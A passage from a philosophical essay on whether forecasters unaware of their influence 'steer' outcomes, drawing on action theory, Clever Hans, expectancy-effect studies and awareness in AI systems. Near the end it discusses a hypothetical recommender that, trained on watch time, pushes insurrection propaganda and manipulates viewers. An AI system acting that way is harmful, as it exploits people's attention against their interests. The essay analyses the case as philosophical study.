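That condition also has a hard case. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knows that it will poison the people inside, and says that he doesn't care and is only doing his job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry counts this as poisoning them intentionally, although he doesn't intend their deaths. Anscombe held that his reply isn't among the answers by which she defined intentional action. An editor who knows that high forecasts fill the fair, and prints them only because printing forecasts is his job, is in the same position. If steering requires intending the outcome,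 he isn't steering anyone, even though he foresees the crowds every year.

### When the plan works by luck

An intention doesn't guarantee steering either. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) discusses a well-known example in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man intended the death, acted on that intention and caused the death, yet it would be odd to say that he intentionally shot his enemy dead. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also come earlier, as when someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes.

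The same thing could happen at the fair. An organiser who wants a crowd sends the newspaper a forecast of 1. The newspaper loses it and prints a pompous apology, people joke about the apology, and a crowd comes out of curiosity. The organiser's action brought the crowd he wanted, but only by luck.

Many defenders of causal theories reply that the intention must guide the behaviour while it is under way, not just set it off. Di Nucci thinks these repairs fail and that we should start from control instead. He admits that our intuitions about control don't prove that a theory of action needs a separate condition for it. But steering can't be accidental, so an account of steering can hardly avoid some such condition. Since the organiser's intention is not enough without control, this raises the question of whether control alone would be enough.

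### The pupil, the driver and the spider

In passages that Di Nucci quotes, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a person's movements count as action if she guides them as they occur, whatever caused them beforehand. He calls behaviour purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, provided that whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustments. This condition is very close to the one that separated the thermostat from the marble in a bowl.

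Purposive behaviour is not always action, though. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this helps her see, but she doesn't widen them. A mechanism in her eyes and nervous system guides that movement. If she raises a hand to shade her eyes from the sun, she guides the movement herself.

Guidance doesn't require constant correction. Frankfurt's example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. He is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. As long as the road stayed straight, we couldn't tell him from a sleeping driver by watching from the roadside. The selected forecaster that has settled on 1 but still tests other numbers is coasting in roughly this sense, since a better score for another number would change what it publishes. If the town locks the forecast at 1, readers see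 the same number, but the forecaster can no longer change it.

Frankfurt also used spiders to argue against explaining action by intention. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of university lecture notes, lays out the argument in steps:

- There is a contrast in a spider's life between what it does and what merely happens to it.
- The contrast in human lives is the same one.
- Spiders have no intentions.
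- So intention can't explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore can't explain it in people.

Spiders may have intentions. In experiments that Jackson and Cross described in 2011, a jumping spider called *Portia* sat on top of a pole, where it could see a lure made from a dead spider. To reach the lure, it had to climb down, lose sight of it, and choose between two other poles, only one of which led there. Sometimes it had to walk past the wrong pole or head directly away from the lure first. It chose the right pole significantly more often than the wrong one, without having tried either route before.

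This doesn't prove that *Portia* has intentions, but it makes the third step much less secure. The lecture adds a dilemma. If spiders have intentions, the argument fails. If a simpler kind of representation guides them, we no longer have grounds for saying that the contrast is the same in spiders and people, because different things might produce it in each. Choosing a simpler animal, which makes it safer to deny intentions, also makes this second problem worse.

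Human actions provide a better argument. The philosopher Kent Bach pointed out that someone may scratch an itch or duck under a flying object so automatically that the action is not intentional in any way. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and Their Actions*, likewise hold that some human actions are not intentional however we describe them. A defender of Davidson could say that the person who ducks has a standing intention to avoid being hit. But that intention seems to be added to save the theory, and it is not obvious that such a general intention could explain why someone ducked on a particular occasion.

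### Whose guidance?

Frankfurt's view doesn't settle when guidance belongs to an agent and when it belongs only to a mechanism, as it does when a pupil widens. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* draws the line between a whole animal and its subsystems. The circulatory system transports nutrients, but we don't say the animal transports them. A macaque searching a bush for raspberries guides its attention from place to place until a bright object appears at the edge of its view and captures its attention.

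According to Buehler, the macaque guides its search when its central executive system controls the search. In primates, this system coordinates the other systems, switches between tasks, keeps relevant information in memory and inhibits distractions. He conjectures that agency in other animals may require only some central structure that unifies their capacities.

By that test, the selected forecaster doesn't guide anything as an agent. It has only one task, so it has no other task to switch to and no distractions to inhibit. It also isn't part of a larger agent, the way a pupil that responds to light is part of a person.

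Other accounts relax the requirements for agency in different ways. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, defends a primitive kind of agency that doesn't require intentions but still belongs to a whole organism, which rules out all the forecasters. Fulda argues that bacteria can be agents without cognition, because they respond to the opportunities and dangers around them too adaptively to count as mere machines, although they can't respond to reasons as people can. The refitted forecaster follows a single fixed rule, so it seems to be the kind of automaton he contrasts with bacteria. The selected forecaster adapts more, but only by comparing numbers on one scale.

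Alvarez and Hyman go furthest, since they hold that there are inanimate agents. If a river can be the agent that wears away its bank, then the forecaster can be the agent that fills the fair, but so can the faulty printing plate. This sense of agency is too broad to settle the question of steering, because it includes a river that isn't aiming to widen its valley.

These accounts disagree about who or what acts, but they don't necessarily disagree about steering. The pupil reflex reliably keeps the amount of light reaching the retina within useful limits, despite disturbances and without anyone intending it. We can say this without first finding an agent. Buehler's test is therefore a good reason to deny that the selected forecaster performs actions, but not that it steers. A defender of the intentional account can still insist that steering is an action by definition. That would exclude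 the forecaster, and we would need another word for what it and the pupil reflex do.

### "I am going to take a walk"

People make predictions about themselves as well as about fairs, and many of their predictions about themselves bring about what they predict. Anscombe began with the observation that "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" is usually an expression of intention. Either can be a lie, and either can be sincere but turn out false. As with the student's remark about failing her exam, Anscombe told the two apart by the justification the speaker would give.

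Anscombe also noticed that a person can intend one thing and predict another. Someone can say "I am not going to" to express an intention and "I am going to" to express a belief about the same act. A man trying to give up smoking might intend not to smoke at a party but expect that he will, because he has smoked at every previous party. He isn't contradicting himself, as he would be if his intention were simply a prediction.

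In her best-known illustration, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by crossing out "butter". If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

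The refitted forecaster corrects its number when it is wrong, as the detective corrects his list. If it publishes 0.7 and half the fairs sell out, it changes the number. The organiser treats his 1 as a shopping list, so when the crowd is too small, he pays for a poster. The selected forecaster publishes 1 every year, although only 80% of the fairs sell out. As long as no other number scores better, it changes neither the number nor the crowd.

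### Intention as a special kind of expectation

The philosopher David Velleman argued that an intention is a kind of prediction. In his theory, it is an expectation that makes itself true, is motivated by a desire for its fulfilment, and represents itself as having both features. When you tell a waiter that you'll have the salad, you are both deciding and predicting, and the prediction comes true because you made it.

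Velleman needs something to connect the expectation to the behaviour, and in his early work it was a general desire to know what one is doing. If I expect to take a walk and then stay on the sofa, I no longer understand myself, so that desire gives me a motive to do what I expect. He later replaced the desire with an aim that works below the level of the person's own thoughts.

Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, gives an example to show why the theory mentions desire. An insomniac believes that he won't fall asleep, and he realises that this belief is keeping him awake. He knows the belief is self-fulfilling, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. If he were a night watchman whose belief came from a desire to stay awake, it would be much more plausible to call the belief an intention.

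The requirement that an expectation represent itself in this way excludes a different sort of case. A nervous speaker badly wants her talk to go well. The wish makes her optimistic, the optimism steadies her voice, and the talk goes well. If she thought of her optimism only as a guess about how the talk would go, it wasn't an intention, even though a desire produced it and it helped make itself true.

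The *Intention* entry collects the main objections. One is that the theory seems to turn too many beliefs into motives. If people have a general tendency to do what they expect to do, then someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should have a motive for doing so. Michael Bratman called this the problem of promiscuity. Velleman can deny that the expectation of tripping is an intention, since it doesn't come from a desire to trip, but his account of motivation still predicts that the person has some motive to trip.

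Other objections rest on cases where people intend to do something without expecting that they will. Davidson's example is a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. A forgetful person may intend to post some bills on the way to work but doubt that he will. Holton suggests that such people have only partial beliefs and so, perhaps, only partial intentions. That seems plausible for the bills. It seems less plausible for the carbon copies, because the man is trying wholeheartedly even though he is only partly confident of succeeding.

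A deeper complaint is that forming a belief because one wants it to be true is normally a fault. Paul Grice said that on such theories a decision would be "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman replies that the diner may expect whatever she likes, because whatever she expects will come true. A 1992 review of *Practical Reflection*, the book in which he set out the theory, argues that such an expectation can't be knowledge, because when it forms it is neither true, nor justified, nor caused by the facts. The demand about truth is too strong, because it would mean that a prediction of a bank failure couldn't be true if it caused the failure.

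The complaint about justification needs a better answer. A forecaster who knew the fair's response function could work out beforehand that a forecast of 0.5 would be accurate once published, and so could justify publishing it. The diner can reason similarly if she knows that she does what she decides. But this reasoning supports "I'll have the soup" just as well as "I'll have the salad", as it would support a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 in the newspaper that might start a bank run. In both cases, the evidence doesn't settle which prediction to make. The diner chooses hers according to what she wants, and it is hard to see that choice as part of predicting.

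Rae Langton doubts that people can form beliefs in this way. Holton asks us to imagine a box containing a card that has whatever colour we believe it has. Even if we know this, wanting the card to be red doesn't seem to help us believe that it is. Someone who managed it might still be making a mistake about what beliefs are for, since beliefs are supposed to fit the world and not the other way round.

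Even if Velleman's theory is wrong about people, its conditions show what an unaware predictor lacks.

| Prediction | Helps to make itself true | A desire for its fulfilment motivates it | Represents its own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diner's "I'll have the salad" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The insomniac's "I won't sleep" | Yes | No | Yes |
| The refitted forecaster's 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| The selected forecaster's 1 | Yes | No, though selection does a similar job | No |

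An unaware predictor must fail the last condition, whatever else we build into it, because it isn't aware of its influence. The condition about desire is less clear-cut. The selected forecaster has no desires, but it keeps the 1 partly because the 1 helps to fill the fair. This is only partly like the diner's desire, because the diner wants the salad in particular, whereas the forecaster would keep any number with a good enough score. The insomniac shows that awareness isn't sufficient on its own, because he knows exactly what his prediction is doing to him and wants it to stop.

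### Predictions that reflexes make true

Active inference, the theory in neuroscience that treats action as a way of making predictions come true, resembles Velleman's theory, except that the nervous system makes the predictions rather than the person. On this theory, when you raise your arm, your nervous system first predicts the sensations of a rising arm. The muscles are still sending signals from an arm at rest, and reflexes reduce this error by contracting the muscles until the signals match the prediction. For this to work, the nervous system must briefly give little weight to the evidence that the arm isn't moving. Otherwise it would correct the prediction, and the arm would stay where it was.

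Both perception and action, on this theory, reduce a quantity called free energy. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, give a formula for it, which we can write as:

F = −ln P(o | m) + D

Here o is what the system senses and m is its model of the world. The first term is surprise in the technical sense, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the system sensed. D measures how far the system's present guess about the causes of its sensations is from the best guess its model allows. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two guesses match.

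Suppose an animal is too hot, and its model gives a probability of 0.95 to being comfortable and 0.05 to being too hot. Its surprise is then −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Working out that it is standing in full sun can reduce D to zero, but while the model stays the same, F can't fall below 3.0 unless the animal senses something else. If it moves into the shade and cools down, its surprise falls to −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar distinction between learning and steering.

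A well-known objection is that an animal governed by this principle should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in it. The usual reply is that surprise depends on the animal's model. If the model gives a high probability to being fed, the animal will become more and more surprised, in the technical sense, as it starves in the dark. Another reply applies to animals that plan. Beni and Friston describe them as reducing expected free energy, which is the expected cost of a course of action minus the information they expect to gain from it. A woman with a hot cup of tea may risk burning her tongue with a careful sip to find out how hot it is. An animal in a dark room may likewise look for the light to gain information.

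The reply about models meets the objection but creates another problem. An animal that has eaten nothing for a week and still "predicts" that it will be well fed is predicting very badly. It searches for food only because the evidence doesn't change this prediction. Such a prediction functions like a thermostat's setting or a desire, and calling it a prediction doesn't explain why the animal's model contains food and not something else.

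Active inference uses the word "prediction" for two different things. One is the signal to the muscles. An ordinary forecast describes what will happen, or people use it that way, but nobody uses this signal to describe where the arm will be. If the arm fails to rise, the fault is in the movement, just as the man was at fault for buying margarine. The other is a guess about the world, such as what a shape in the fog is, which the nervous system revises to fit the evidence, as the detective would correct his list. Using one word for both may be good neuroscience if one mechanism really does both jobs, but it doesn't show that every forecaster is trying to make its forecasts come true. The refitted forecaster has nothing like the reflexes, and its number is always revised to fit the evidence.

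The theory also requires much less than Velleman's does. Your nervous system may predict the tension in muscles you have never heard of. You have no desire about that tension, and the signal that predicts it needn't represent its own effect.

### How far ahead does it look?

Beni and Friston accept that their framework applies very widely. A cup of tea that cools to room temperature can count as goal-directed in a basic sense, and so can evolution by natural selection. To separate these from a person who adds milk to cool her tea, they propose grading goal-directedness by the "temporal depth" of a system's model, meaning how well it can represent the past and the future, including what would follow from different actions. The cup loses heat according to the present difference in temperature, whereas the person considers what would happen if she did or didn't add milk.

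How far ahead a system predicts can't be all that matters, since a weather model predicts days ahead and has no goals for the weather. Unlike a weather model, the systems at the top of Beni and Friston's scale represent their own actions as causes of what they will later sense. The scale also seems to measure planning more than goal-directedness. A homing torpedo pursues its ship persistently without needing to model the future. Beni and Friston call their proposal a measure, but they illustrate it with contrasting cases and don't calculate a depth for any actual system.

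Still, both forecasters clearly rank low on the scale. The refitted forecaster copies one set of past results. The selected forecaster resembles natural selection, which Beni and Friston place low because it selects among existing rivals without anticipating how they will fare. The selected forecaster must likewise publish a number before it can register the number's effect. To move up, it would have to predict before publication how readers would react to a 0.5 or a 1, counting its own forecast among the causes, and it would then be aware of its influence.

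## What does awareness add?

The refitted and selected forecasters are unaware of their influence. People also often influence others without realising it, and some later find out, so we can learn from them what the forecasters lack. The best-known case involves a horse in Berlin in 1904.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, read and tell the date, and he often answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which the questioner did not. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, gives these results:

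| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word among placards | 100% of 14 tests | 0% of 12 tests |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 tests | 10% of 31 tests |

Hans also had to see the questioner. When he wore large blinders, he got 89% of answers right if the questioner was in view and 6% if not.

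Pfungst eventually noticed that Hans was responding to small movements by the questioner. Hans began to tap when the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner relaxed, his head jerked up a tiny distance, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20 times.

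Von Osten and the other questioners did not know they were giving these signals, and several still doubted it after Pfungst explained. Pfungst then took the horse's role in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two made the same kind of movement, usually less than a millimetre, and few noticed themselves moving.

These people were unaware of their influence, but the effect depended on their awareness of the outcome. When Pfungst wanted 10 taps and counted "1, 2, 3" up to 10 in his head, Hans tapped 10, but when Pfungst thought "10, 10, 10" without keeping track, Hans tapped 13. The questioner also had to be determined that Hans should tap the number, rather than just passively expect it.

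It is hard to say whether the questioners steered the horse. On the feedback account they did, at least roughly, because their signal to stop came when the taps reached the number they had in mind, though they couldn't take back an extra tap. On the intentional account, they wanted Hans to tap seven and caused him to do so, but they meant him to work out the answer himself, so their success was lucky, like that of the man whose missed shot woke the wild pigs.

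People in the laboratory made the upward jerk with no horse present, so its effect on Hans does not explain why it occurred. But Pfungst thought that Hans stopped at the jerk because von Osten had given him food for stopping. If he was right, then on the selection account, selection had shaped the horse's response but not the signal that guided him.

Pfungst concluded that von Osten had not "trained" Hans, because training in the usual sense requires a trainer who chooses the signals on purpose. He called the horse's skill an unintended by-product of a failed attempt at education. If we drop the requirement of purpose, he wrote, training becomes the same as forming habits and the dispute is only about a word. He also pointed out that the difference meant nothing to Hans, for whom circus training would have been much the same except for the whip.

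### What changed when Pfungst knew

Once he knew the signals, Pfungst could get any answer he liked. He could ask Hans where his head was and have him point to the ground, or ask where his legs were and have him look at the sky. In another task, Hans had to fetch a cloth of a named colour. Von Osten succeeded in 54% of these tests and Pfungst in 56%, even with shouts to correct the horse. But by facing each cloth precisely and timing his calls, Pfungst once got Hans to fetch six cloths in turn without a mistake. The psychologist Carl Stumpf, who previously had little success with Hans, also began to get answers when he deliberately controlled his movements.

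Someone who knows about an influence can also find out why it failed. In front of a large audience, von Osten needed four attempts to get Hans to tap 20, and Pfungst could see that von Osten's premature movements had caused the failures. Von Osten didn't know he was cueing the horse and put such failures down to its stubbornness, so he had reason to correct Hans rather than himself.

Von Osten was partly aware, however. He knew that Hans stopped tapping if the questioner stood up straight, and demonstrated it five times in a row, but he thought this was a whim of the horse that he might still cure. He did not realise that it explained Hans's correct answers.

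Awareness did not always improve control. Pfungst found that his deliberate jerks were less even than his involuntary ones. Some laboratory subjects who learned about their own movements found it almost impossible to suppress them.

A signal could also change without the person giving it being aware of the change. In one laboratory test, a man thought of "left" or "right" while Pfungst guessed which from his eyes. Pfungst raised an arm to guess "left" and lowered it to guess "right". After seven trials, the man's eyes usually went up when he thought of "left" and down when he thought of "right", and he did not know that his eye movements had changed. The test shows that people can learn new signals without knowing it, but not that they learn them because the signals work. The man may simply have linked each word with the arm movement that followed it.

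### Rats labelled bright or dull

Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, tested whether experimenters can unknowingly produce the results they expect. In a study of this kind, 12 psychology students each taught five rats to run a maze. The rats all came from the same strain, but half the students were told that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The supposedly bright rats did better from the beginning, while some of the supposedly dull ones would not leave the starting point.

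Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, reports two such studies, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. If the labels had made no difference, results as strong as these would turn up in about one or two of every hundred studies. These probabilities don't measure how large the differences were.

Students with "bright" rats said afterwards that they had handled them more, and more gently. So they knew something about their own behaviour, unlike von Osten, who didn't know that his head moved. But they didn't know that their behaviour affected the maze results. When Rosenthal told the students about the experiment, some with "dull" rats found it interesting that he had fooled the others, but insisted that their own rat really was dull.

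The students with "dull" rats all wanted their animals to learn quickly so that they could finish and move on to the next experiment. If their expectations slowed the rats down, this happened against their wishes.

Another of Rosenthal's experiments suggests that this was influence without steering. Twelve experimenters each asked six people to rate photographs of faces. For some experimenters, the first two people were accomplices who gave the ratings the experimenter expected; for others, the accomplices gave unexpected ratings. The remaining people's ratings were closer to the experimenter's expectations when the accomplices had confirmed them than when the accomplices had contradicted them. An experimenter who was steering people towards the expected rating should have pushed harder after the early ratings contradicted it. Instead, expectations seem to have followed the early results,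 as the refitted forecaster's number follows the last frequency of sell-outs. However, the evidence is weak because each group had only four experimenters.

Rosenthal also measured how closely experimenters' results followed their expectations. In five groups totalling 36 experimenters, the median correlation was 0.43, so expectations accounted for about 18% of the differences in results. In five other groups, whose 30 experimenters had more incentive to bias the results or clearer instructions to do so, the median correlation was −0.21. Rosenthal thought that experimenters who felt bribed, or who were very aware of wanting a particular result, biased their results against their expectations out of independence or scientific integrity. He did not measure that awareness separately from the incentives. If he was right, knowing about a possible bias replaced it with a smaller one in the opposite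 direction.

Not every study found an effect. Rosenthal mentions a 1962 master's thesis in which eight experimenters gave an intelligence test to 32 people, and the experimenters' expectations made no difference. He wondered whether they had noticed what they were supposed to expect. The question is fair, but if every failure could be explained this way, the theory would be very difficult to refute.

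### Children expected to bloom

Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*, tested the idea in an elementary school in California. They gave the children an ordinary intelligence test but told the teachers that it predicted which pupils were about to make unusual progress. They then gave each teacher the names of about five such pupils, but had picked them at random. A year after the test, the named children had gained more on the whole than their classmates, mostly because of large gains in the first and second grades.

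This design is strong because random selection made what the teachers were told unrelated to anything about the children. In an ordinary classroom, a teacher may expect little of a child because the child is already doing badly, so her expectation can come true without influencing the child.

The study provides less evidence about how the expectations worked. The teachers reported that they had not spent more time with the named children, and the largest gains were in reasoning rather than verbal ability. Both findings count against the idea that the teachers had simply talked to these children more. Rosenthal and Jacobson conjectured that teachers had communicated their expectations through tone of voice, facial expression, touch and posture, "probably quite unwittingly", and called for further research. The teachers may have been unaware of their influence, but nobody had established what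 they did to influence the children.

The teachers expected nothing special of the other children, and the more one of these children gained, the less favourably they described that child. This pattern was strongest in the classes for low achievers. If the teachers also held such children back, they would have been correcting departures from what they expected, as a thermostat does. But the ratings only show the teachers' opinions, and these children had gained despite those opinions.

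Later research found much more modest effects. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of it in 2005 and concluded that teachers' expectations are self-fulfilling, but typically with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 would account for 4% of the variation between pupils. They found that the effects were more likely to fade than to build up over the years, although they might be stronger for children from stigmatised groups. They considered it unresolved whether expectations change intelligence. They argued that expectations often predict how pupils will do mainly because teachers judge their pupils accurately.

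Experimenters' expectations can also affect research on unconscious influence. In a famous 1996 experiment, people who had worked with words associated with old age walked away more slowly afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with more participants and automatic timing, and found no effect. They then led half of their experimenters to expect slow walking and the other half to expect fast walking. The words slowed people down only when the experimenters expected slow walking. The participants didn't know that anything was influencing their pace, and the experimenters apparently didn't know that they were affecting it.

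### Action without conscious sight

These studies are evidence that people can influence others, and perhaps steer them, without being aware of doing so. But everyone in the studies was conscious, and the expectations that shaped other people's behaviour were conscious too, so the studies provide no evidence on whether a being with no experience could do the same.

Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a patient known as D.F., leaving her unable to recognise objects by their shape. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale showed her a slot set at different angles. She couldn't say how it was tilted or turn a card in her hand to match it, but when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. They concluded that one pathway in the brain supports the conscious perception of shape and another guides movement, and that the second still worked in D.F.

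Researchers dispute how far she relied on vision alone. Thomas Schenk reported in 2012 that her fingers no longer opened to match the width of an object when she could see it but not touch it. Milner, Goodale and others replied that reaching for something you can't touch is more like pretending to grasp it, and may use a different pathway. Another objection is that she may have experienced the slot's tilt even though she couldn't describe it, and been able to use that experience for reaching but not for making judgements.

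Even on Milner and Goodale's interpretation, D.F. consciously heard the request, knew there was a slot and meant to post the card, though she did not consciously perceive the slot's orientation, which guided her wrist. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd argues in *Conscious Control over Action* (2015) that unconscious processes contribute a great deal to controlling action, but that some people have exaggerated what this implies, and consciousness still matters. His view fits this case, since unconscious processing guided an action that had a conscious aim. But D.F.'s case can't show whether the experience itself helped or only the information that came with it, because the two were never separate in her.

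### Reasons an agent doesn't know it has

*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill, 2001) distinguishes actions that happen because they are reasonable from actions that happen because the agent sees that they are reasonable. Suppose you run for a bus and miss it by a wide margin. You may not know whether you ran because you thought you could catch it or because the driver might see you and wait. Your running still had a purpose, and one of these may have been the reason for it. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective". In "actions done for reasons", by contrast, awareness of the reason helps to cause the action.

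Butterfill argues that rats can act in the unreflective way. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution, and experimenters then make it ill so that it becomes averse to the solution. When the rat gets the lever back, it presses as hard as before, but once the solution arrives, the rat avoids it and stops pressing. He thinks that the rat still wanted the sugar because it hadn't yet discovered its aversion, and that a simple association between the lever and the sugar can't explain this. So the rat has a purpose, though it surely can't think about its reasons as reasons.

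Butterfill's simplified version of the experiment doesn't quite show this. The selected forecaster changes its record for a forecast only after publishing it and seeing the result, so it too keeps publishing a forecast for a while after the forecast has stopped being useful. A rat that stored a value for pressing the lever, and revised that value only when it encountered the sugar again, would behave in the same way without wanting anything. Butterfill mentions that the real experiments had controls he leaves out, and accepts that a better theory of association might explain the result.

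For the other kind of action, he describes a driver, Tom, who wants to impress his passenger and overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom's action has a purpose, but it is irrational by his own standards. If he had wrongly believed that she liked fast driving, he would have been mistaken rather than irrational. Awareness of reasons therefore adds a new way to fail, which is to act against one's own judgement. The selected forecaster can publish a number that scores badly, but it can't fail in this way, because it has no judgement about why it should publish anything.

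A forecast of 1 would be an unreflective action only if the program that made it had a purpose and cared about the outcome. Butterfill's distinction doesn't settle whether the program meets those conditions, but it does show that being unaware of a reason doesn't mean lacking one.

### Stopping, finding another way and answering for it

One argument that awareness matters is that a system has to represent its influence in order to limit it. Suppose the town tells the fair forecaster never to move the chance of a sell-out more than five percentage points from 0.5. A program that represented the response function, 0.2 + 0.6p, could calculate that it had to keep its forecasts between about 0.42 and 0.58. The selected forecaster cannot apply the rule. Someone else could restrict its forecasts, but then that person would be the one who knew about the influence.

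This kind of awareness helps a system to stop, but isn't enough by itself. Some people in Pfungst's laboratory learned that they were moving their heads but couldn't prevent it. Awareness also isn't needed for every kind of stopping, since a thermostat switches off a furnace without representing its own effect on the room. But awareness makes it possible for a system to stop because of its influence. The program that stays within the town's limit does this with a few lines of arithmetic, and nothing in the calculation seems to require experience.

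Awareness also helps when circumstances change. When the newspaper moved the forecast to an inside page, the selected forecaster needed new trials to find a better number. A program with a model of its readers and information about the move could calculate the best-scoring number before the next fair. If its goal were a full fair rather than a good score, and its model included posters as well as forecasts, it could order a poster, as the organiser did.

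A self-model without experience would do this work as well. Take the navigation service that clogs a clear road by sending everyone to it. A service that predicted the effect of its own advice could send some drivers each way. It would have to represent its recommendations as causes of the traffic, but it wouldn't have to feel anything about the queue. (Whether training would produce such a self-model in the first place was the subject of the argument about Predict-O-Matic.)

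It is less clear what it takes to answer for an influence. If someone had asked von Osten why Hans stopped at seven, he would have said that Hans had worked out the sum. Von Osten could not explain or defend his cues, because he didn't know he was giving them. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that people are responsible for an action only if they are aware of the facts that give it its moral significance. He counts people as aware of information when it is readily available to them and can guide a wide range of their thought and behaviour. He thinks that without this awareness, people can't check what they are doing against everything they value.

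Levy's argument is about what information does, so if he is right, a system without experience could in principle meet this condition. But it would need much more than a correct model of its readers. The information would also have to reach whatever sets the system's priorities, and the system would need values to check it against. A forecaster that could print "my forecast raised the chance of a sell-out by 24 points" would have an accurate account of its influence but no values for judging whether the town ought to have a larger crowd.

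Some philosophers would say that being answerable for something also requires the capacity to feel guilt or care about the people affected. This is the best reason to think experience matters, because it isn't obvious that a self-model could replace caring. But it concerns answerability, and a system could steer very effectively without being answerable to anyone.

### Awareness as a set of abilities

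Researchers studying artificial systems have recently tried to describe awareness without making claims about experience. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, define it as a system's ability to process, store, retrieve and use information for goal-directed action. They leave open whether machines could be conscious, and argue that waiting for an answer would delay the assessment of systems already in use. People in aviation and robotics have long used "situation awareness" similarly, to mean how well a pilot, team or robot keeps track of what is happening.

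They want any assessment to suit the system's domain, to cover several dimensions instead of giving one score, and to work for a single machine or a swarm. It should predict how well the system will do its tasks, and describe abilities in terms general enough to compare with those of other systems. Separate dimensions are important for predictors because a forecaster could track ticket sales, weather and rival events very well and still have nothing that represents its own readers. A single high score for awareness would hide that gap, which von Osten also had.

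But we can't use their definition to decide whether a forecaster steers, because it describes abilities that serve goal-directed action. We need to know whether a system has a goal before we can say how aware it is. For the refitted forecaster, that would depend on whether we counted matching the last frequency as a goal.

Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also separates what a system does from what, if anything, it feels, but wants to monitor both. He would assess function using indicators that other researchers have drawn from theories of consciousness, and feeling using integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a physical system is organised. That theory is highly controversial, and Das assumes for the sake of his question that AI systems will become conscious. The separation is useful even without that assumption. Engineers could give the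 fair program a model of its readers, change how the readers respond and check whether the program adjusted its forecast in advance. If it did, they would know that it was aware of its influence, but not whether it had experiences.

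## Is unintended steering manipulation, and who answers for it?

Most philosophers who write about manipulation would say that the fair program didn't manipulate a woman who rushed to buy a ticket because it forecast a certain sell-out, though she might feel that it had. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors describe the usual view that a manipulator intends, consciously or unconsciously, to get someone to do something, and shows too little concern for that person as an agent. The program has no intentions, so on this view it can't manipulate anyone.

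Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention to manipulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Marcia Baron thinks the intention requirement is met if someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how, even if they aren't aware of that aim. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Both views cover people who are unaware of their own aims, but not systems that have no mind.

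Pepp and her co-authors test the usual view on an imaginary recommender. An engineer builds it to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows propaganda urging insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this. The horrified viewers seem to have been manipulated, although nobody intended to manipulate them.

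*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) considers whether the intention might instead belong to the company, its staff or the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own, and a company's carefully controlled statements are poor evidence of them. Each employee may truthfully say that he didn't foresee the result. Whether an algorithm can have intentions is even more controversial. An accusation that depends on finding an intention will therefore often fail for lack of evidence, even if one exists.

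### A stranger who looks like an old flame

Manipulation could be defined without intention, as any influence that bypasses or subverts someone's reasoning, but Pepp and her co-authors think this would include too much. For example, Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated him, even though the stranger's face bypassed his reasoning.

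They therefore add the condition that the influence must be present partly because it tends to affect people in this way. The recommender shows propaganda partly because it keeps people watching longer than they would rationally choose. In the other case, the effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way. This condition closely resembles the selection account of purpose.

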